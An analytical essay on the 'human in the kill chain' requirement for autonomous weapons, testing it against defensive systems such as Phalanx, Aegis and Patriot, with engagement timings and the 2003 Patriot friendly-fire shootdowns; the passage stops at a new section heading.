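# The "human in the kill chain" requirement and defensive weapons that already fire on their own

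## What the requirement asks for and the argument against it

The "human in the kill chain" requirement is that a person take part in every decision to use lethal force. Governments, campaigners and companies propose it, in varying words, as a limit on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target that no person has chosen. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, states the moral idea behind the requirement in its title and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

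For decades, navies have used a gun that can fire by itself, the Phalanx, which the US Navy has deployed since 1980. It is a close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic weapon that shoots down missiles and aircraft just before they reach the ship. According to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. US ships have relied on the Phalanx in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of Yemen.

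If a person must decide on every lethal attack, then a Phalanx gun in automatic mode breaks the rule, or the rule permits more than its wording suggests, or the gun is an exception that needs to be justified. The problem remains even though the gun mostly shoots at missiles, because it also defends against aircraft, which can have people in them.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US Navy's description of the Phalanx gun lists these steps. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of a doctoral dissertation, quotes the Navy as saying the gun has "its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions".

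Search is the sweep of a sensor across an area. Detection picks out an object from the background. Evaluation determines whether that object is a threat and, if there are several threats, which to deal with first. Tracking follows the object closely enough to aim at it. Engagement is the use of force. Kill assessment determines whether the target is destroyed, and so whether to keep shooting at it or move to the next one.

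A person can carry out any of these links, whether by watching the radar picture, classifying a contact, pressing the firing key or checking what is left afterwards. People can also act from outside the chain. The commander who sends the ship out and sets the rules for opening fire acts before the search begins, as does the operator who switches the gun to automatic. Someone with a stop control can intervene while the chain runs. The dispute is mostly about selecting a particular target and engaging it, because most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person or a machine performs those two functions.

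The kill chain can extend beyond a single weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after aiming and firing during the war in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system. A ship's gun is a simpler case because the whole chain runs inside one machine.

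### In, on and out of the loop

Most people who argue about these weapons describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target or target group before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of such weapons as robots that "select targets and deliver force under the oversight of a human operator". A weapon is fully autonomous in the strict sense only with the human out of the loop, when it selects and engages targets by itself and nobody can step in.

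The US military defines its own terms in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update, followed by annual reviews. Three terms in the 2023 glossary match the loop positions, though less closely than people tend to assume.

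A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

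Under the definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, as long as the operator keeps control over selection. The operator may select a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a model of tank or aircraft.

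The Phalanx's classification depends on that clause. A sailor who turns on the automatic mode in effect sets the gun to fire at any incoming object that fits a description. The sailor has selected a class of targets rather than an individual target or a discrete group, so the gun in that mode is an autonomous weapon system under the department's definition. If the sailor approves each shot instead, the gun is semi-autonomous. The label describes the mode of operation and gives little information about the hardware or the sophistication of the software.

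Even a discrete group of targets can scatter after a human has chosen to attack it. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The department's definitions leave open whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one based on the original human choice.

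The three American terms cover two categories, semi-autonomous and autonomous, because operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon system "includes, but is not limited to, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The glossary has no separate name for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop.

Common usage differs from the directive's glossary. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), written for members of Congress, equates the directive's autonomous weapon system with "full autonomy" and a human out of the loop, then presents supervised systems as a contrasting category. Many specialists have talked this way for years. *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), a post from the think tank CNAS early in the debate, states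 that autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today", with the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, as a notable exception. The Phalanx had been at sea for 34 years by then, so the post makes sense only if supervised defensive weapons do not count as autonomous.

So the same ban may or may not cover a ship's gun, depending on how the reader defines its terms. Suppose a treaty prohibited "autonomous weapon systems". Under the Pentagon's definition, every navy with a Phalanx would have to disable its automatic mode. Under the Congressional Research Service's definition, a navy could keep that mode as long as a sailor stood by who was able to stop it. "Fully autonomous weapons", the phrase over which the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026, is ambiguous in the same way.

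### Three readings of the requirement

Even with clearer vocabulary, the rule that "a human must decide" does not specify what the person has to decide or when, so it can be read in at least three ways.

On the approval reading, a person must approve each attack, so a Phalanx in automatic mode does not meet the requirement. This reading, called "human in the loop", is probably how most listeners understand the requirement.

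On the veto reading, a weapon meets the requirement if a person can stop each attack, an arrangement called a human "on the loop." The Phalanx meets it if the operator is watching and can intervene, though the operator may not be able to do anything useful with a stop control when a missile is about to hit the ship.

On the activation reading, it is enough that a person decided to switch on or launch the weapon, knowing roughly what it would do. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, holds that the commander who authorizes the use of the Phalanx and the operator who switches it on both exercise human judgment. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the human's role as someone who "starts the loop". On this view, the human input is large, and all of it comes before the weapon starts operating. The Congressional Research Service explains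 current US policy in much the same terms. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

These readings cannot be ranked from strict to lax, because a weapon can satisfy one and fail another. A "fire and forget" homing missile can satisfy the approval reading, since a person picked its target, and the Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous. But the person who fired it may have no way to call it back, and therefore no veto after launch. A supervised gun fires without a person's approval, but a person can stop it.

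Officials switch between the readings, sometimes within one department. Horowitz points out that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in Directive 3000.09 and that the drafters left them out on purpose. The department instead requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Senior defense leaders still sometimes refer to a human-in-the-loop requirement as if the department had one. Horowitz thinks this is because people confuse two loops. The tactical loop concerns the individual weapon, while in the operational loop someone always authorizes the mission and is accountable for it. Horowitz would drop the loop language for autonomous weapons and talk about human judgment. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners and diplomats prefer, has no agreed definition either. The US government has opposed it, arguing that it implies a degree of supervision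 that many ordinary precision-guided weapons already fail to meet.

### The argument

The case against the requirement exploits this spread of meanings. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. Armed forces already field defensive systems that select and engage targets without a human decision on each target.
2. If the requirement calls for such a decision, these systems break it, and states will not give them up.
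3. If governments loosen the requirement until these systems pass, fully autonomous weapons pass too.
4. No other principled and checkable difference separates the defensive systems from fully autonomous weapons.

Therefore states either do not keep the requirement or have a requirement that excludes nothing.

This argument is a dilemma and is valid in form, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. It doesn't settle whether weapons should have more autonomy or less. People who want more can use it to argue that the requirement is confused and should be dropped, while people who want less can argue that the trouble began with the Phalanx and that such guns should be banned along with other autonomous weapons.

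Premise 1 is a factual claim. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air and missile defense system, and drones of the Harpy class. Each can, "under defined conditions", select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Much depends on what those conditions are and how often crews use the automatic modes, which the next section covers first. The Harpy does not support premise 1, because it seeks out radars to destroy and is hard to describe as defensive. Its inclusion suggests that the line between defensive and other weapons may be hard to draw.

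Premise 2 combines a logical claim with a prediction. The logical claim follows from premise 1, because a system that does not involve a person for each target cannot satisfy a rule that requires it to. The prediction depends on how little time there is to respond. According to The Cove's essay, neither a human in the loop nor a human on the loop really works when an engagement is time-critical, and a navy that believes this will not readily trust its ships to human reflexes. The account of defensive systems in service examines how short that time is. The later section on American rules and bills tests the prediction by looking at how officials and legislators treat these weapons when they write restrictions.

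Premise 3 needs more support than its wording suggests, because there are two ways to loosen the rule. One is to require that a human be able to veto an attack, rather than approve it. A fully autonomous weapon would still fail this looser rule as written, because by definition nobody can stop it. The argument therefore also needs the claims that the veto over a defensive gun is often nominal, and that if a nominal veto is enough, a designer can add a stop button to any weapon and call it supervised. Whether this is fair depends on what a supervisor can really do, which the section on stopping the weapon covers.

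Accepting activation in place of approval would allow many more weapons to meet the requirement. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where communications are down. A commander has authorized force and a pilot has launched the missile, which then finds a target with its own seeker. Nobody can overrule it. Horowitz counts this as human judgment at both levels, as with the Phalanx. A critic would reply that somebody launches every weapon, so this test would not exclude any. The section on switching the weapon on discusses whether activation can mean something more demanding.

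Premise 4 rules out the remaining ways to distinguish the ship's gun from the fully autonomous weapon, which rely on something other than the human role, such as what the weapon is for, what it shoots at, or where and for how long it operates. The ICRC post's call for a prohibition on anti-personnel weapons draws such a line by target. To defeat premise 4, a line must be principled, meaning that it tracks whatever made people want the requirement in the first place, and it must hold as automatic engagement spreads beyond ships and bases. The section on defence, target and place examines which candidates are principled, and a separate section covers the spread of automatic engagement.

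Outsiders also have to be able to check that the requirement is being met. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, shows why this is difficult. Anduril has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission under the supervision of an operator "on the loop". But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each engagement. An inspector who took the drone apart might find nothing to show which arrangement a given army uses, so a treaty that relied on the difference would need another way to check.

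## What defensive systems already do without a person deciding

In automatic mode, a Phalanx gun runs the whole kill chain, from search to ceasing fire, without waiting for an operator. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to firing, then shows a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires the gun, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual.

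### A Phalanx engagement, step by step

According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the search radar turns 90 times a minute, or once every two-thirds of a second, and picks up an incoming missile about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away. The software then tracks the contact and checks whether it is getting closer, whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. The gun does not fire on a contact that fails any of these tests.

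None of these tests checks whether the contact is friendly. Friendly military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query (identification friend or foe), but the Phalanx does not recognise the answer. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship can pass all three tests. The training manual lists missiles and high-speed, low-level aircraft among the targets the gun engages automatically.

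At about 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), the software confirms the threat and ranks it against any others, and a second radar locks on. The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km), although its rounds are fully effective only within about 1.5 km. While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing bullets. The computer compares the two paths and adjusts the aim until they meet, without any correction from a gunner. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a sales brochure, gives a top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

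The gun stops shooting when its target disappears from the radar, or when the target's speed and direction change abruptly as its airframe breaks up. The software then moves to the next threat and can process up to six at a time. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists "cease fire" among the automatic functions.

The crew of a Phalanx does most of its work before an engagement. Sailors load the gun, switch it on and select the mode, and the operator can adjust the speed limits. During the engagement, the operator can manually override the system to disengage a target. In automatic mode, the class of targets the crew selects is therefore anything inbound that could hit the ship and is within the speed limits. Premise 1 is true of the Phalanx.

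How often navies use the automatic mode is harder to establish, partly because officials describe it loosely. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote a British defence minister who told Parliament in 2014 that the Phalanx was one of the few British weapons for which a human did not acquire the target. The minister added that a human still had to authorise the release of weapons. This may have meant that a sailor approves every burst, in which case the Royal Navy was running the gun in manual mode and met the requirement, read as a demand for human approval of each firing. But if the minister meant that a sailor authorises the switch to automatic mode, the assurance would be true of any navy's Phalanx.

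### Aegis, Patriot, Trophy and Iron Dome

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles that reach much farther than a gun. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar can track more than 100 targets at once.

The crew writes the rules that determine what Aegis does with those tracks. *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a US Navy commander (Montgomery, 2019), calls these rules "doctrine statements" and describes them as if-then conditions on a contact's position, altitude, course, speed and type. Unlike the Phalanx, Aegis also uses the friend-or-foe reply. A rule might classify as hostile any air contact that flies below a certain height and above a certain speed, heads for the ship and gives no friendly reply. Crews write the rules before a deployment, based on what they know about local threats, and should revise them when the ship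 moves to another region. Once a track meets the conditions for a hostile threat, the system can compute a firing solution, choose a weapon and launch it with no human intervention.

The Navy does not normally let Aegis fire on its own. It requires human action before engagement through doctrine statements, which can require an operator's permission, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch, which physically disables the missile launchers. These controls make Aegis a human-in-the-loop weapon, whereas without them the human is on the loop.

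Aegis's fully automatic setting is called Auto-Special. Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, mentions it in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop* while rejecting the idea that Aegis shows fully autonomous weapons are nothing new. Scharre thinks a fair comparison would be a ship whose crew set Aegis to "full auto-special", pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off. Scharre does not dispute that Aegis can fire by itself. The disagreement is over whether supervision makes enough of a difference, which is a question for premises 3 and 4.

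Ships without Aegis can have similar options through the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a vessel's radars, guns, missiles and decoys. According to the Navy's training manual, the system can show operators a "recommend engage" display or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons or launch the decoys itself.

The Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, grew out of the same late-1960s period of research as Aegis, but the Army and Navy developed different training and doctrine for their systems. Bode and Watts collect conflicting descriptions of the Patriot. In one, only the final launch decision needs a human, while in another, the weapon can apply lethal force with little or no direct human oversight. Both can be right, because the Patriot has an automatic mode that crews need not use. The type of target also matters. John Hawley, a Patriot specialist whom Bode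 and Watts quote, considers ballistic missile engagements "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

Vehicles have less time than ships to stop an incoming weapon. Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, uses sensors and launchers to destroy rockets and missiles just before they hit the vehicle carrying it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) dates Trophy to 2007 and a Russian predecessor, Drozd, to 1983. A rocket travelling at 200 metres per second from a launcher 100 metres away arrives in half a second. Nobody inside the vehicle could notice it, judge it and approve a shot in that time, so such a system has to fire by itself to be of any use. Trophy is a poor example of a lethal decision, though, because it shoots at a rocket in flight.

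Published descriptions of Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets, don't make clear whether its crews must approve each launch. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, grouped Iron Dome with the Phalanx as systems that offer "an opportunity for a human override", which describes a veto. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that operators have seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which could mean either that they must approve a launch or that they can only veto it. Iron Dome is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument.

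### How many seconds a crew has

Premise 2 holds that states will not give up automatic engagement, and the usual reason is speed. The time available to a ship's crew is a matter of geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away, so a missile skimming the waves stays hidden until it comes over the radar horizon. For an antenna at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in metres, the distance to that horizon in kilometres is roughly

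d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

The constant comes from the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. With the antenna 20 metres above the water and the missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 28 km away. The table below shows how long a subsonic missile (300 metres per second) and a supersonic one (800 metres per second) take to cover this distance and the distances in a Phalanx engagement.

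| Point in the missile's approach | Distance | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the radar horizon | 28 km | 92 s | 35 s |
| Phalanx begins its track | 18.5 km | 62 s | 23 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 12 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 5 s |
| Enters effective gun range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 2 s |

These are best cases because they assume the radar finds the missile as soon as it can. The Navy's training manual gives a comparable figure from practice, less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

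The table shows that an operator has about 19 seconds between the radar's lock and the opening of fire on a single subsonic missile, and a trained sailor who expects an attack can press a key in that time. Against a supersonic missile the interval is 7 seconds, which is tight but may be enough. Scharre and Horowitz hold that these systems defend where it would be "physically impossible" for a human to approve each engagement and still defend effectively, but the table does not support this for a single subsonic missile. The number of missiles matters more than their speed. If six arrive together, the operator has about three seconds for each subsonic missile and little more than one for each supersonic missile.

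The time it takes to press a key is also a poor measure of the time it takes to make a decision. In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but they don't have to identify the light. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and decided to fire four minutes after it appeared on radar. This was a single case, during a skirmish with gunboats, so it doesn't establish how long such judgments normally take. But the requirement is meant to protect human judgment about whether a contact is hostile, and in this case four minutes were not enough. A sailor with 19 seconds can accept the computer's recommendation but has little chance to examine it.

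A ship usually has more time to respond when the target is a crewed aircraft. An aircraft flying at 100 metres comes over the same ship's horizon about 60 km away, and at 250 metres per second it takes four minutes to arrive. At 10,000 metres it is above the horizon from more than 400 km, although a radar may not detect it that far away. The argument from speed is therefore strong for sea-skimming missiles but much weaker for most crewed aircraft, the targets where firing the ship's gun could kill people.

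States still have reasons to keep the automatic mode. Navies built guns like the Phalanx after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was in standby mode. NavWeaps concludes that the gun does not work unless somebody has turned it on, though the crew had not armed the ship's decoys either, and nobody can know whether the gun would have stopped both missiles. But officers remember cases like this when someone proposes to remove the automatic mode.

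Montgomery argues from an invented case in which a destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea has its Aegis system set to wait for permission and its launch key turned off. A salvo arrives at three times the speed of sound, and the ship is lost because its crew reacts too slowly. Montgomery concludes that policy assumes more time for human judgment than crews will have. The story is persuasive about the worst case, but the US Navy has chosen to accept some risk of that outcome to reduce the risk of firing by mistake.

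Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators suggest why. Operators see the use of lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility. They also distrust the system because weather and coastal clutter can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do, and because they do not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact.

A weaker version of Premise 2 still holds given this evidence. The US Navy has kept the ability to fire automatically, and the table shows a good reason for keeping it. But the Navy's practice also shows that a navy can normally require human approval and hold the automatic mode in reserve. A rule requiring approval whenever time allowed would match much of what Aegis crews already do, but requiring it every time would prevent them from using the automatic mode at all.

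On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in five or six seconds. The distance alone does not establish whether a sailor approved the burst. A confirmed combat use of an automatic mode came in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy chaff and hit an American battleship.

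In 2005, the US Army also began mounting the Phalanx on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. By 2008, according to its manufacturer, the system had defeated 105 attacks.

### How common these systems are

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-supervised autonomous mode, the figure that bears most directly on premise 1. They name all 30, but some may only have had such systems in development. In one passage the 30 countries "use" these systems, and in another they "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa seems to be included because of a vehicle protection system that had not yet entered service. The count may also be too low, since they say 25 navies have the Phalanx but name only 16 of its users.

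The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave a larger figure in 2017, estimating that 89 states operate air defence systems. That estimate does not show how many of those states have systems with an automatic mode, or how many use it. Bode and Watts cite another 2017 estimate, that more than 45 states have a total of about 2,000 close-in weapon systems on ships. Most modern weapons of this type can fire automatically, so 45 is probably a better guide than 89 to how many countries have ship defences that can fire on their own, as the Phalanx can.

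Bode and Watts looked at fewer systems in more depth. Their catalogue covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. It leaves out vehicle systems such as Trophy. Each entry describes which functions the machine performs and how upgrades have changed them. Where data exist, it also gives the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room a person has to intervene.

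Five of the close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. The designers of an Indian ballistic missile defence system say it is so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have reduced what operators do, and that states have come to treat this smaller role as normal without debating it.

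The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is fairly good. It comes from open sources, many of them manufacturers' brochures. Bode and Watts warn that firms may exaggerate and that crews' operating rules are mostly secret. A system may have an automatic mode that its owner never uses. Bode and Watts also chose some of their cases because the weapons had shot down airliners, so the catalogue does not show what share of the world's air defences work this way. The claim about what states treat as normal is more interpretive. Governments did buy and upgrade these systems with little public argument about the operator's role, but the US Navy's human break on Aegis suggests that at least one owner has considered the matter and set a limit.

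### Automation and autonomy

A defender of the requirement can accept all of this but argue that it doesn't matter because a Phalanx is automated and only autonomous weapons are the problem. The choice of word is partly tactical. Bode and Watts point out that "automated" implies more human control, so people who want to avoid criticism of a weapon have a reason to prefer it. Salespeople have the opposite incentive, and General Dynamics advertises the Phalanx as the only deployed weapon of its type capable of "completely autonomous" searching, tracking and engagement.

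The distinction between automated and autonomous machines could still be real, and it might rest on any of several things. The roboticist Alan Winfield calls a machine automated if it runs through a fixed sequence and autonomous if it acts on sensor readings. By that test, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, and so is a Phalanx, because it uses radar to aim its gun.

Roboticist Noel Sharkey calls a robot automatic if it works in a structured environment and autonomous if it works in an open one. For a ship's gun that detects fast inbound objects, empty ocean is a fairly simple environment, but a strait with airliners overhead is not. By Sharkey's test, the same gun could go from automatic to autonomous as the ship sailed from the ocean into the strait.

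British military doctrine documents from 2011 and 2017 defined autonomy much more narrowly, requiring that a system be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". This definition made it very easy for the government to keep its promise not to possess fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee objected that the definition hampered Britain's part in international talks and asked the government to bring it into line with other countries' usage.

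Predictability is the most promising basis. Scharre and Horowitz describe a spectrum that runs from simple mechanical responses, such as a tripwire, through rule-based systems to machines whose behaviour nobody can predict by inspecting the code. The Phalanx, with its three tests, belongs in the middle. Someone who switches on a rule-based gun can know roughly what it will shoot at, which may not be true for a weapon that has learned to recognise targets. But Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries on the spectrum, and the Aegis operators' doubts about their own doctrine statements suggest that a long list of rules can also be hard to predict.

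If a person must decide on each lethal attack, a machine that fires on its own violates the requirement whether it follows three fixed rules or uses a trained neural network, because nobody has decided on that target. Predictability may be a good reason to worry less about a Phalanx, but then the rule people want is a limit on unpredictable weapons rather than a human decision on every attack.

Common definitions of autonomous weapons, including those of the Red Cross and the Pentagon, do not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that these definitions cover far more weapons than people assume. Some examples are not defensive. Russia and China have a sea mine, the PMK-2, that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, so the mine in effect selects its own target. CNAS (2021) describes missiles that scatter guided submunitions over a group of targets.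 Each submunition then selects one of them without human intervention. These submunitions do not count as autonomous weapons only because the Pentagon makes an allowance for target groups.

Scharre and Horowitz draw the opposite lesson, arguing that any definition covering a wide range of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong because it misses what is new about future ones. That is reasonable advice for drafting a rule about future weapons. It does not support the claim that a person decides on each target in existing ones, because it assumes that existing weapons are not the problem. Their proposed definition still covers the Phalanx in automatic mode, and they acknowledge that supervised defensive systems are an exception to the view that autonomous weapons do not yet exist.

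## Whether a person who can stop the weapon controls it

Scharre and Horowitz treat supervised weapons as a separate class, which makes sense only if the supervisor can change what happens. Premise 3 assumes that the supervisor of a defensive system mostly can't. Requiring approval before each shot can give a person as little control as a veto does, because someone who approves everything the computer recommends only delays the shot.

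To refuse an attack for a good reason, an operator needs time to think and information from another source to check the machine's output against. The operator also has to know how the system classifies targets and when it tends to go wrong. Even a soldier who is allowed to refuse has little reason to if superiors would punish a failure to stop a missile but forgive a mistaken launch. Bode and Watts draw up a similar list from their study of air defence accidents. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise those decisions instead of over-trusting the machine. Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

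Most of the evidence on whether crews meet these conditions comes from investigations of disasters. Nobody investigates when an operator correctly overrules the computer, so the evidence can show how vetoes fail but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot's automatic mode, a battery fires unless the operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the computer's logic. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

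The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track for a friend-or-foe reply, got none, and launched. The Tornado was just under 18,000 feet up and had begun its descent.

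The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a sailor has against a sea-skimming missile. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also trained them on generic threats, but not to recognise false alarms. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were very broad.

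The crew also had almost no independent information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew took the lack of a reply as confirmation that the track was hostile, but the computer had already used the same silence as one of its criteria for classifying it.

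In the Ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, so a person approved the attack and the engagement met the requirement under the approval reading. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were running in automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew had a veto and did not use it. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and disciplined no one.

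After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told units to leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then pick a target but not fire. On 2 April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because only the standby setting had kept the system from firing, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

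Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley describes the mechanism in more detail, while Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for something much faster. The human safeguard failed in both accounts, in Hawley's because the person using it misunderstood what the order would do, and in Central Command's because several people made the same mistake and took their agreement as proof.

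An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same war. If the Patriot force had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. In fact, two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts an alarm because the system is rarely wrong about any one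 aircraft overlooks how far aircraft outnumber missiles, and the Army had taught its crews to make this mistake. The board found that the "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it called for more operator control.

### What training can mend

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, led the Army's own follow-up work. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that nobody should expect crews to stay alert in those conditions, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. They notice problems late, need time to understand the situation, and lose the skills they no longer practise.

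The Army made this worse by cutting crews' training and putting less experienced people at the consoles. It had become complacent after its apparent success with the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Instructors taught rote drills and certified soldiers who could complete them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

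Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If so, the same Patriot with the same stop control can have a human on the loop in one unit and out of the loop in another. This strongly supports the suspicion behind premise 3. Hawley has a stake in the diagnosis, having warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper that it ignored. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust the system.

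A defender of the requirement can reply that bad training is fixable, and the Army did fix some of it. It accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the computer's classification. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. These restrictions made it harder to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anybody can obtain permission.

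Hawley thinks these repairs fell short. Training did not get much longer, soldiers still rotated out before they became proficient, and crews in later tests made the same kinds of errors when events didn't follow the script. Some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, keep people alert around dangerous machinery for years, so the task isn't hopeless. But Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system. Hawley also doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode, which crews would need against a mass of ballistic missiles.

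### When people misread a machine that was right

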